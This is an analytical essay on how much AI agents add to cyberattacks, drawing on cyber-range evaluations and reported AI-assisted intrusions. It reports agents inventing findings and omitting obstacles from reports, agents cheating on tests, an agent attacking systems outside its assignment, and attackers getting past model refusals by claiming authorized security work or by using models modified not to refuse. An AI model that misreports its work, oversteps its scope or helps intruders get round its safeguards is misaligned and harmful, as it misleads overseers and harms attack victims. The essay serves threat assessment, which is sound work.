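A larger token budget gives an agent more room to notice mistakes and try another approach. The Decoder reports that in Lyptus Research's study, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from two million to ten million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, adds that the higher figure came from rerunning the failed tasks with ten million tokens. The model therefore got a second attempt at those tasks as well as a larger budget.

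The second attempt could account for much of the gain. If attempts were independent, two tries at the old budget would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to 5.5 hours under the half-life model, or to nearly 11 hours on a curve as flat as GPT-5.2's. Real failures tend to repeat, so the second attempt probably adds less than this. An attacker can also rerun failed attempts, so it may not matter to him whether the gain comes from the second attempt or the new budget.

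AISI has cleaner evidence for the effect of token budget alone. With 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest hacking tasks, and without the limit it solved the sixth on every attempt too. AISI also tests whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. For models released up to February 2026, it reported that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on these ranges by up to 59%, but even at the full 59%, the models used more than six times as many tokens per completed step.

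### How often models finish a 32-step attack

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. The best run up to February 2026 completed 22 steps, which represented about 6 of the 14 hours. The step count therefore overstated how close the model was to finishing.

By May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower," in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a result of 6 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and 3 in 10 with 7% to 65%, so the gap between the models on the first range could be chance.

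AISI does not give a price per attempt, but it allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. If every attempt used the full allowance, Mythos Preview used 167 million tokens per completed attack and GPT-5.5 used 333 million.

If all 32 steps were equally likely to fail, a 60% completion rate would mean 98.4% reliability per step, and a 30% rate would mean 96.3%. A difference of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate. These figures already include the agents' recoveries from mistakes, which are easier on a range without active defenders. In a defended network, some of the same mistakes would end the attack. A completed run also counts for only 14 credited hours, or 0.3% of an OC3 campaign.

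Long attacks also require skills that short tasks don't test. According to *Model Evaluation*, Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Codex, an older OpenAI model, performed well on individual problems but was unreliable at putting techniques in order and recovering from failed actions over a long scenario.

### Can machines check the work?

Software on a cyber range records whether a step succeeded, but an attacker often has only the agent's report. In at least one real espionage campaign, agents invented findings. Newer models don't necessarily report more honestly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work.

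False findings can use up a lone hacker's time even when running the agents costs almost nothing. Suppose agents report 1,000 weaknesses, of which 50 are real, and a person needs half an hour to check each one. That takes 500 hours, more than four times an OC2 attacker's 120 hours. If an AI checker screens the reports first, confirming 90% of the real weaknesses and wrongly confirming 5% of the false ones, it passes on about 93, which the hacker can check in 46 hours. The checker misses five real weaknesses, and more than half of the reports it passes on are still false.

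Running an exploit is a much better test of whether it works than asking another model. An attacker who has a copy of the vulnerable software can run the exploit automatically and record whether it gains access. AI agents are therefore well suited to searching for weaknesses in widely used software, since they can fail thousands of times in private and keep only the exploits that work.

Automatic tests still need some supervision, because agents can satisfy a test without doing the task. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and its staff also look for it by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs. Testing one model involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, including repairs to the testing system.

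Much of the work in a campaign can't be checked automatically. A computer can confirm that a password works, but not that the account belongs to someone worth watching or that a folder of stolen designs is genuine. Agents still need people to correct them in office and research work, where quality also depends on judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look complete but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. The neuroscience study found that agents sometimes submitted a worse solution than one they had already reached, so attackers would have to save and compare earlier versions themselves.

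A result is worth checking more carefully when more later work relies on it. Suppose each month-long task in an OC3 campaign has a 5% chance of containing a hidden mistake, and nobody notices the mistake until ten more tasks have built on it. Each mistake then wastes 1,920 credited hours, so the expected loss is 96 hours per task. A gang paying people for those hours should be willing to spend up to 96 hours checking each task. An attacker with cheap agents might skip the check and redo the work, provided the mistake did no damage in the victim's network.

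Some checks can also expose the attacker. To find out whether a stolen password still works, the attacker has to log in, and the defenders may be watching that account.

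## What does staying undetected cost, and can AI agents do it?

Attackers may decide against many useful actions, such as testing a stolen password, because somebody could notice. This kind of operational security takes effort throughout an attack. Attackers have to learn how the target normally works to know what would look odd there. They then work more slowly than they could and pass up openings that seem too risky.

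If defenders find the attackers anyway, the attackers lose much of what they have built. An essay in Lawfare points out that victims can revoke the stolen credentials, patch the flaws and remove the malware. A patch also protects everyone else who installs it, so the attackers may need new tools for later targets. States lose more because they reuse the same tools and infrastructure many times. Lohn notes that states maintain deniable networks for launching and controlling attacks. If one careless operation exposes such a network, other operations that depend on it may have to stop.

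Hours are a poor measure of the work of staying undetected because much of it consists of not acting. A gang member who spends an afternoon deciding not to log in has used four staff hours and produced nothing an evaluator could time. An agent that sets off an alarm while breaking into a machine usually gets the same credit as one that breaks in silently. The damage from a lapse also doesn't depend on how long the lapse took. One careless command at the end of the eleventh week of an OC3 operation can waste the 4,400 hours ten people have already put in.

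### The subversive trilemma

Hackers face much the same trade-offs as spies, argues Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Both secretly exploit a system that somebody else designed and can repair, so discovery usually means failure. Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, describes three things that attackers want:

- speed, the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect
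- intensity, which combines how badly the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects
- control, both over the systems the attackers have entered and over the effects they cause

Other things being equal, attackers who gain speed, reach or control tend to lose some of the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, and they make more mistakes. Reaching more systems gives more victims a chance to notice. Tighter control takes longer to prepare and usually means fewer targets. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took five years to develop, and an antivirus company still found it after it spread far beyond the plant.

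Maschmeyer tests the theory on five operations against Ukraine by hackers he links to the Russian state.

| Operation | Preparation | Aim or reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | disrupt a national election | backups restored service before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | damage equipment and cut power in Kyiv | damage failed, power back in 75 minutes |
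| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | destroy data on as many machines as possible | measurable harm to Ukraine's economy, and to bystanders |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | few targets | spread stayed under control, negligible effect |

The last two rows fit the theory best. NotPetya was quick and very large, but it got out of control. BadRabbit took twice as long and stayed under control, but it achieved little.

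The attacks on the power grid fit this pattern less well. The 31 months run from May 2014, when the hackers began the first grid attack, so they include the 19 months in the row above. Counted separately, the second attack took only 12 months, although it was more ambitious than the first. The extra year also gave the hackers little control. They overlooked that the equipment reversed network addresses, so it could not process their commands.

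Discovery didn't always end an operation either, evidently because it hurts an attacker only if somebody responds. Every power company hit in 2015 had found the intrusion months earlier, but none of them acted. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success mainly to luck.

The study covers five operations, so its results suggest a tendency rather than a general rule. Four were by the same group, which could learn from its own mistakes. The study also includes only attacks that manipulate, disrupt or damage systems, not espionage.

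Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's conclusion of "limited utility" ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. They disagree about how useful hacking is to states. A ransomware gang wants money rather than a shift in the balance of power, so its crimes can be profitable even if the trade-offs are real.

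### Would AI relax the trade-offs?

AI would most plausibly help with speed. The group behind the 2015 attack needed 14 months to learn how to operate the power equipment after finding a way into the control software. Agents that can quickly read manuals and reverse-engineer software might need far less. An attacker could then reach the same number of targets with the same control sooner, or use the time saved to prepare more carefully, though the trade-offs would remain.

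More labor might also have prevented some of the mistakes in Ukraine. In 2014 the hackers missed the election commission's backups, and a more thorough search might have found them. The 2016 address mistake would have been harder to avoid, because testing the commands beforehand requires similar equipment.

Sometimes an organization, rather than its technology, makes operations slow. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could contribute within hours, because the organization it inherited from the National Security Agency was built for patience. If that is right, AI agents would speed up Cyber Command very little until it changed how it makes decisions.

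AI helps less when an attacker wants to reach more targets without losing control. Each additional victim may notice the attack, however many agents the attacker has. The agents can also get out of control. Maschmeyer compares spies who behave erratically under pressure with malware that escapes its makers' control. One example is the Morris worm of 1988, a supposedly harmless program for mapping networks that disrupted much of the early internet. An agent that attacks targets nobody assigned, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations, creates the same problem. An attacker who uses AI mainly to move faster and hit more targets is likely to lose control of the attack, as happened with NotPetya.

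### Tests with someone watching

An early Google DeepMind test of AI hacking included operational security, which covered avoiding discovery, hiding who was responsible and adapting. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a model Google has long since replaced, on 50 unpublished challenges. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, compared with 30% on writing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

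The 40% probably represents six out of 15 challenges, because no other split fits both the four percentages and the total of 11 out of 50 if each challenge belongs to only one group. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 68%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on these challenges because they depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. Success on a puzzle that ends after 30 commands doesn't show whether a model would stay careful for three months.

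Newer tests use whole networks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys that play no part in the attack. Some of the networks have antivirus software or honeypots, fake systems meant to catch intruders. In some, an AI agent defends the network by reacting to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

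The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded on 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. The agents adapted and quickly regained access when antivirus software deleted their files. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. They also took many steps on machines with no weakness to exploit, each of which could attract attention in a real network.

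Liu and colleagues score agents by the machines they take over, so noise lowers an agent's score only if a defense stops the agent. Each task is also limited to 500 steps and two hours, so an agent cannot wait, say, a day for a safer moment.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, because it tests the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, with and without AI defenders. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags with no defenders, 18 to 21 when a defender protected a single machine, and none when defenders protected every machine. One of these complete defenses cost $1.31 in model fees.

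That result flatters the defenders, who blocked traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A company with customers couldn't do the same.

Two smaller but more realistic networks gave more mixed results. On the first, a simulated technology company, the unopposed attacker took over 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes. Against a defender it took over six in 12 hours 9 minutes, or about four-fifths fewer machines per hour. It still gained control of the company's central account system. The defender had changed the users' passwords but left the default passwords on its own monitoring system, which had recorded the users' new passwords.

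The second network simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker set off 4,157 alerts, an average of more than two per second, in the 32 minutes before the defender noticed it. Sixteen minutes later the defender had shut it out, and the attacker took over no machines in the remaining six hours.

With no defender, the attacker had taken over this whole network, but it needed about 48 hours over several sessions. It had three machines at the end of its first session, which lasted about 4 hours, and eight at the end of its second, which lasted about 11. The defended run lasted just under seven hours, so the defender probably saved only a few machines in that time, not the whole network.

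Noticing the attacker early didn't guarantee a good defense. On the company network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours. The attacker still took over 11 machines from the smaller model, which never changed the passwords and later locked itself out. A count of alerts therefore measures how noisy an attacker is, but not how much the noise hinders the attack.

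All the defenders on the two more realistic networks had a 30-minute head start and administrator access to every machine. The researchers ran each pairing of network and defending model only once. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises like this one.

The Last Ones, AISI's best-known range, doesn't penalize agents for activity that defenders could detect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the score depends on how many of nine milestones an agent reaches, and that AISI's ranges have no active defenders.

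| Test | Defenders | Does noise lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | none | no |
| Liu and colleagues, eight company networks | antivirus and honeypots in some, an AI defender in some | only if a defense stops the agent |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, undefended runs | none | no |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, defended runs | AI defenders | only if a defense stops the agent |

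Few tests include defenders, and none in the table deducts points for an alert. Labor-hour estimates therefore rest mostly on work done where being detected has no consequences. For an operation that depends on secrecy, the share of those hours that turns into usable attack work, *a*, could be close to zero or not much lower than in an undefended test. People would also lose time and get caught on a defended network, which lowers *p*. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that *a* falls when defenders are present, but they did not test human attackers against the same defenders, so their results don't show whether the correction factor *k* also falls.

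### Hiding for months or for hours

A spy reading a ministry's mail has to stay hidden for as long as the mail is worth reading. A ransomware gang has to hide only until it has encrypted the victim's files, and then it announces itself. Someone who steals a single set of files, such as a model's weights, may not care if the victim finds out the next day.

If defenders have the same chance *d* of finding an intruder each day, the intruder's chance of staying hidden for *n* days is (1 − d)^n. The daily risks in this table are hypothetical.

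| Daily risk of discovery | Still hidden after 1 day | After 10 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 84% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 16% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | practically never |

An agent with a 20% chance of being discovered each day would succeed in most thefts that take one day but would be useless for six months of espionage. The same test result can therefore justify a high estimate for ransomware and a very low one for espionage.

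Speed helps attackers because it shortens their exposure. If the daily risk of detection is 1%, a gang that needs 90 days has a 40% chance of staying hidden throughout, while agents that finish in six days have a 94% chance. But each noticeable action also carries a risk, however quickly it happens. Suppose there is a 60% chance that none of the gang's actions is noticed. The gang's overall chance of staying hidden is then 24%, while agents that take the same actions in six days have a 56% chance. If the agents take about 2.7 times as many noticeable actions, their chance also drops to 24%, which cancels the advantage of their speed.

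AI agents have a different advantage in long operations because they can wait almost for free. Most of a six-month stay in a network is waiting, and a gang has to pay its members during that time or find them other work. Labor-hour estimates leave out this saving because waiting doesn't complete any tasks.

### Exposure that comes with using AI

AI agents may be easier to recognize than people. The Business Times' *‘Not how humans act’* quotes Reuben Koh, who says he can tell when AI is attacking a network because "no human would do it that way." Human attackers have traditionally moved through a network carefully over days or weeks. An attacker who slowed his agents to that pace would lose much of their speed advantage. Koh's remark is one person's impression, and he can't count the AI attacks he failed to recognize.

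Recognizing an AI agent also doesn't reveal who sent it. A human team's habits can help investigators connect one attack to another, but different criminals who use the same model may leave similar traces. Maschmeyer distinguishes clandestine operations, which hide the activity, from covert ones, which hide who is responsible. In those terms, AI could make an attack less clandestine but more covert.

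Renting a model creates a further risk, because every instruction and result passes through the provider's computers. The provider may be able to read them, close the account and give the payment details to the police. METR's reconstruction of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much investigators can learn from such records. But those agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, so the case doesn't show how much data providers keep about ordinary customers.

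Attackers can avoid these records by running a model on their own hardware, but this limits them to models whose developers publish the weights. Liu and colleagues tested three such models inside company networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 12% of the tasks, GLM-5.1 on 11% and Kimi-2.6 on 6%, compared with 32% for GPT-5.5. At those rates, an attacker who switched from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have lost more than 60% of his successes. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7, which is available only through providers and scored 15%, would have lost him only 20%. Newer open models have probably changed these figures since June 2026.

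Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. An attacker who rents it leaves billing records with another company, though that company may never see what the model does.

### Do fewer people mean fewer leaks?

Replacing people with agents removes some of the oldest threats to secrecy, because agents don't boast, quarrel over money or change sides in a war. The advantage grows with the size of the team they replace.

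Conti's history gives a very rough estimate of the risk of a leak. It had about 100 people on its payroll and two large leaks in the 20 months that its surviving chats cover, or one leak per 1,000 person-months. At that rate, an OC3 team of ten working for three months has about a 3% chance of a leak, and an OC4 team of a hundred working for a year has a 70% chance. A lone attacker who used agents to do the OC3 job would reduce the chance of a leak by less than three percentage points, while a small group that could do the OC4 job with agents would reduce it by far more.

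Two leaks are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and at least one of the leakers was probably not on the payroll. Conti is also well known partly because it leaked, which biases the rate upward. Intelligence agencies vet their staff and can prosecute them, so a state's OC4 team probably leaks much less often than Conti did and has less to gain from replacing people with AI agents.

A criminal who works alone with a rented model also exposes his operation to the model's provider. The provider can report him without risking prison, whereas human accomplices would have risked it by going to the police.

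## How much human work remains in real AI-assisted intrusions?

No criminal directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But since November 2025, AI developers, security companies and governments have described intrusions in which people used AI agents to attack real victims. These cases provide a rough check on the hour count because several include details of what the attackers still had to do themselves and what they gained. They are not experiments, though, and no investigator has timed skilled people on the same work.

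### Minutes of approval for hours of work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it links to the Chinese state using Claude Code for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic does not say how many people or agents were involved.

People chose the targets and built the software that split each attack into small tasks for copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials on other machines and sorted the stolen data. They needed a person's approval before exploiting a weakness, using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, or settling which data to take.

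Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The human share is smaller in its two worked examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes; in the other, the ranges were two to six hours and 5 to 20 minutes. If the person's shortest time went with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the person worked for 3% to 6% as long as Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude had to wait for the person to respond.

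The estimate probably misses some human labor. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests to Claude, and couldn't see work that people did elsewhere, such as checking results by hand. Many results needed checking, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, for example, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer operations, but has no figures for those teams' work.

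If "effort" means hours, even a human share of 10% to 20% would rule out the lone hacker who reaches OC3 with 120 hours of his own work. He needs 4,680 hours of AI work but could direct only 480 to 1,080. A 4,800-hour operation would take 480 to 960 hours from people. By this estimate, AI replaces eight or nine of a gang's ten members, and the other one or two still work for three months.

### From six hours to no one at the keyboard

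By the second quarter of 2026, some criminals were letting agents run with much less human approval. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* covers the third-quarter report from Google Threat Intelligence Group. In one case, an attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and used them to run a team of agents. In less than six hours, the agents planned, built and carried out a theft of thousands of credentials from other organizations, fixing problems themselves as they went.

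The campaign lasted six hours, but that doesn't measure how much human work it took. The attacker first had to break into the cloud systems. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that he also gave the agents sets of instructions prepared in advance, and it compares the campaign's scale and speed to those of larger groups with more resources.

Large hauls of stolen data can make the hour count misleading. Google also found an exposed server on which another automated system managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as keys to cloud and AI services. If a skilled person needed 12 minutes to find, sort and check each one by hand, the collection would represent 4,760 hours of work, almost exactly the total for an OC3 gang. But a skilled person would write a program to do this, as criminals did before they had AI, so a fair estimate would count the time needed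 to write the program and keep it running.

When the report came out in September, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, but within two months it had. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on another exposed server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google had not previously seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a person involved.

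*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) calls the attack "fully automated", which is broader than the evidence supports. People had built and configured the system, which a comment in its settings described as a pilot, and had obtained access to several AI models for it. Google thinks the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that a person also chose the targets. The server held stolen data and scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it (Business Standard, *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*), but Google's claim that no human was involved covers only finding and exploiting the flaws.

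Writing exploits is a natural place for full automation to start, because they can be tested automatically, but many still don't work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of nonworking exploits written with AI appeared online, and security researchers had the extra work of checking each one.

Some attackers don't pay for their agents' work either. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders used a victim's cloud account to run AI models. The charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million, the maximum budget of an OC3 operation. An attacker with stolen access can afford many retries and duplicated tasks until the victim notices the charges.

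### What the operator's skill adds

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, is based on prompts, instructions and other files that attackers left on computers where they used AI. Talos concludes that an attacker's skill largely determines how much he can achieve with AI. The table lists six of its cases. Some of the people involved may have been doing legitimate security work, and the mailing operation was not an intrusion.

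| Operator | What AI did | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who wanted to flood websites with traffic | wrote the software | the model began to object, and he couldn't make repairs alone | basic attack software |
| Junior to intermediate security tester | more than 500 commands in 64 sessions | about 1.9 million password guesses failed | no login from those guesses |
| Intermediate intruder with weaker programming skills | helped build tools to scan sites and collect data | some features didn't work as described | data from 54 targets, with 9,180 on the input list |
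| Experienced bulk mailer with weaker programming skills | built and ran the mailing system | repeated faults, many of which AI had introduced | a working but unreliable system |
| Chinese-speaking operator, skill not rated | more than 4,200 actions in two sessions | an attempt to take over a server failed | access to private camera recordings |
| Operators of Hephaestus, an attack system with over a dozen kinds of agent | whole campaigns without supervision | little or no sign of refusals | several organizations compromised, mostly in Southeast Asia |

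The number of actions does not reliably predict the result. The tester's agent spent much of its effort on guesses that produced nothing, while the Hephaestus operators got into several organizations without watching their agents.

The bulk mailer couldn't have written the system himself, but his knowledge of email helped him notice when something was wrong. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, he recognized that this was implausible and made the AI investigate. He had to do this repeatedly, and the AI spent a substantial part of the sessions repairing faults caused by its own earlier changes. If a labor-hour estimate counted the time a skilled person would need for every repair, the AI's mistakes would increase its estimated contribution.

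Talos's conclusion is partly circular. Its researchers judged the operators' skill from the same files that contain the results, so an attacker whose AI wrote broken software may look less skilled for that reason alone. The researchers also can't tell how the same people would have done without AI, which they would need to know to measure uplift.

A case from June 2026 seems to contradict them. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who breached at least 14 companies by giving his agents instructions as vague as "recon this." Claude then looked for exposed services, found possible weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected data.

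The malware research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions, about 70 for each company known to have been breached. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were already at least a generation old. The models raised only ten policy violations across all the sessions, and the attacker usually got past them by claiming to be doing authorized security work.

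He reached his limits after the break-ins. Claude estimated what each victim's data might be worth and eventually suggested ways to profit from it, but OALABS found no evidence that he made any money. He was also careless. He copied his agents onto a server he had hacked, and the server's owner downloaded everything in his working directory. He asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education history, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude.

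So skill matters less for getting into badly protected companies than for what comes afterwards. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning from November that Artex, a free AI tool for security testing, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. The novice's record is consistent with that warning, but neither is evidence that such people can extort a company, sell what they steal or stay hidden.

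### Many agents under one operator

In October 2026, the security company TrendAI published an analysis of servers used in three sets of attacks. On one server, someone had used the open-source testing tool CyberStrikeAI to divide the work among 44 agents, which handled everything from the first search for weaknesses to the final report. According to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), the agents tested at least 19 organizations for weaknesses within a short period, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI confirmed serious breaches at some of the 19 but found no evidence of success at most.

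According to NDTV, the agents wrote a report on every organization in the same format, with a separate log of evidence. A gang would otherwise have to pay someone to do this work, and an estimate of labor hours might include it. But the reports on targets where the agents made no progress had little value to a thief.

TrendAI doesn't say how many people ran the 44 agents, so we can't estimate the human share of the work from that case. In its third case, an experienced attacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI inferred this use of AI from the style of the scripts, but is confident of it.

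*BOSSAI*, published on 4 November by the security and backup company Acronis, is more informative about the work of managing agents. One operator in Taiwan ran 12 agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical and personal data.

The operator had trouble getting his agents to attack. Commercial models helped him build the system but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. He turned to models on his own hardware that had been modified not to refuse. These were less effective, lacked computing power and made frequent mistakes. Refusals had barely hindered the novice in the June case, but they kept this more ambitious operator from using the best models for his attacks. Acronis doesn't know whether the commercial models would have helped if he had forged proof of permission.

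The agents also produced more data than he could handle, some of it invented. He had told them not to bother him with questions, so they decided on their own to skip potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, that they judged out of scope. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake and attacked systems outside its assignment. An operator who reads little of what his agents write is unlikely to catch either error in time.

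Attacks of this kind are now common enough to count, at least roughly. The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026) reports that GMO, a Japanese internet company, found six servers that used Artex almost exclusively against Japan. Eight of the companies attacked disclosed in September and October that data had leaked or might have leaked, according to The Straits Times' *Security firm finds China-linked AI agent behind Japan cyberattacks*. By mid-November, an investigation led by JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination center for computer security incidents, had found about 1,000 servers that it suspected of supporting AI-driven attacks. Most of the servers hosted tools such as Artex, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*. The number of attackers can't be worked out from the number of servers, because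 one person can run several servers and several people can share one.

### Which attacker level do the results resemble?

The investigators did not use RAND's scale. The last column of this table is a judgment based on the results they reported.

| Case | People | Agents | Known result | Level it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | not stated | groups of Claude copies | a handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | OC3 or higher |
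| Six-hour credential theft | not stated | a team, size not stated | thousands of credentials | OC2, on a large scale |
| Novice with 14 victims | 1 | Claude Code and Codex | at least 14 companies breached, no known income | OC2 |
| exploit_agent | not stated | a team, size not stated | data stolen from some victims | OC2, perhaps OC3 for its exploits |
| CyberStrikeAI | not stated | 44 | serious breaches at some of 19 organizations | OC2 |
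| BOSSAI | 1 | 12 | confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services | OC2 |

The top row is the only case in which the attackers clearly got into several high-value targets, and it also has the least evidence of uplift. A well-resourced state group may have been at OC3 or OC4 before it used Claude. Anthropic says the attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools, so the campaign doesn't look like the best such a group could do.

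Most of the other cases involved many easy break-ins, which aren't equivalent to one difficult one. The attackers largely exploited old flaws, default passwords and systems left open to the internet. One operation used 12 agents and another used 44, compared with the ten people in an OC3 gang, but neither is known to have done what ten experienced professionals could do to one well-defended network in several months.

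The novice's results are the easiest to compare with a human team's. In the SaferAI-led model, an OC3 crew makes 200 attempts a year and gets in 10% of the time, which gives 20 break-ins. The crew's ten members work 20,800 hours a year, so each break-in takes 1,040 staff hours. At that rate, breaking into the novice's 14 victims would take 14,560 hours, equivalent to three whole OC3 operations. The novice apparently needed less than five months.

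He earned much less than the crew. The model gives each break-in a 30% chance of a ransom payment. If each of his 14 break-ins had independently had that chance, the probability of earning nothing would have been 0.7%. His logs may not include everything he earned, and his victims may have been easier targets than those in the model, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. He probably couldn't do, or never tried, the part of the job that makes money.

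Whether the hour count overstates or understates what AI adds to an attacker therefore depends on the attacker's goal. It might well be too low for someone who only wants to break into as many companies as possible, but it is far too high for a ransomware business. None of these cases gives a value for *k*, because nobody has estimated how long people would have needed to do the agents' tasks or how much of the agents' work came to nothing.

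Experts on state hacking also disagree about how capable AI has become. TrendAI's (2026) review of the first half of the year describes an agent that explored a target's network and moved through it on its own, and TrendAI's director of cybercrime research calls AI a "teammate." But Nicholas Butts of Microsoft told NDTV in October that the AI state hackers are trying out is still far from matching the best humans. Both can be right, since RAND's OC4 teams need a hundred people with several kinds of expertise, and an agent can do useful work on such a team long before it can replace the best members.

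### Careless attackers are easier to study

Most of the detailed evidence comes from attackers who made a mistake. Google found exploit_agent and the store of 23,800 secrets on servers that their owners had left exposed. OALABS got its logs from a man who kept his agents on a stranger's machine. Talos collected files that attackers had left "accidentally exposed online," according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Such research will rarely cover gangs that wipe their computers and run their own models.

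The bias could be large. Suppose half of all attackers who use AI are careful about operational security, and investigators find 5% of the careful ones but 50% of the careless. Then only one known case in eleven would involve a careful attacker, and someone who judged by the known cases would conclude that nearly all AI-assisted attackers are careless.

Google observes that current agent tools "trade stealth for velocity", but this may reflect which attacks it can identify. The tools leave traces in network traffic and code, and Google would either miss an attack that left no such traces or record it as the work of a person. Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

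Confirmed cases can also make attackers look too successful, because victims are more likely to investigate a break-in than a failed attempt, and may never learn that an agent made the attempt. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five AI-agent attacks confirmed by Switzerland succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. That 80% success rate is far higher than any on the attackers' own servers, which also record failures. Captured servers are therefore better evidence of how much work attackers waste, though victims' reports are better evidence of the damage.

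Evidence about human gangs has a similar selection problem, because a gang that kept too few records to leak might have wasted less time than Conti did. Selection therefore distorts both *a* and *p*. The errors would cancel in *k* only if they were equally large, which we have no reason to expect.

The companies that investigated these intrusions have a commercial interest in what they report. Cisco, TrendAI and Acronis sell protection against attacks. Anthropic and Google sell AI models, including for use in defense, and Google promoted one of its security products when it announced the exploit_agent case. Anthropic also published no technical traces of the espionage campaign that outsiders could check, so readers have to trust its figure of 80% to 90%. But it volunteered that Claude had invented findings, which reflects poorly on its own product. Acronis devoted much of its account to refusals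 and failures, even though describing a smoother operation would have made the threat seem greater.

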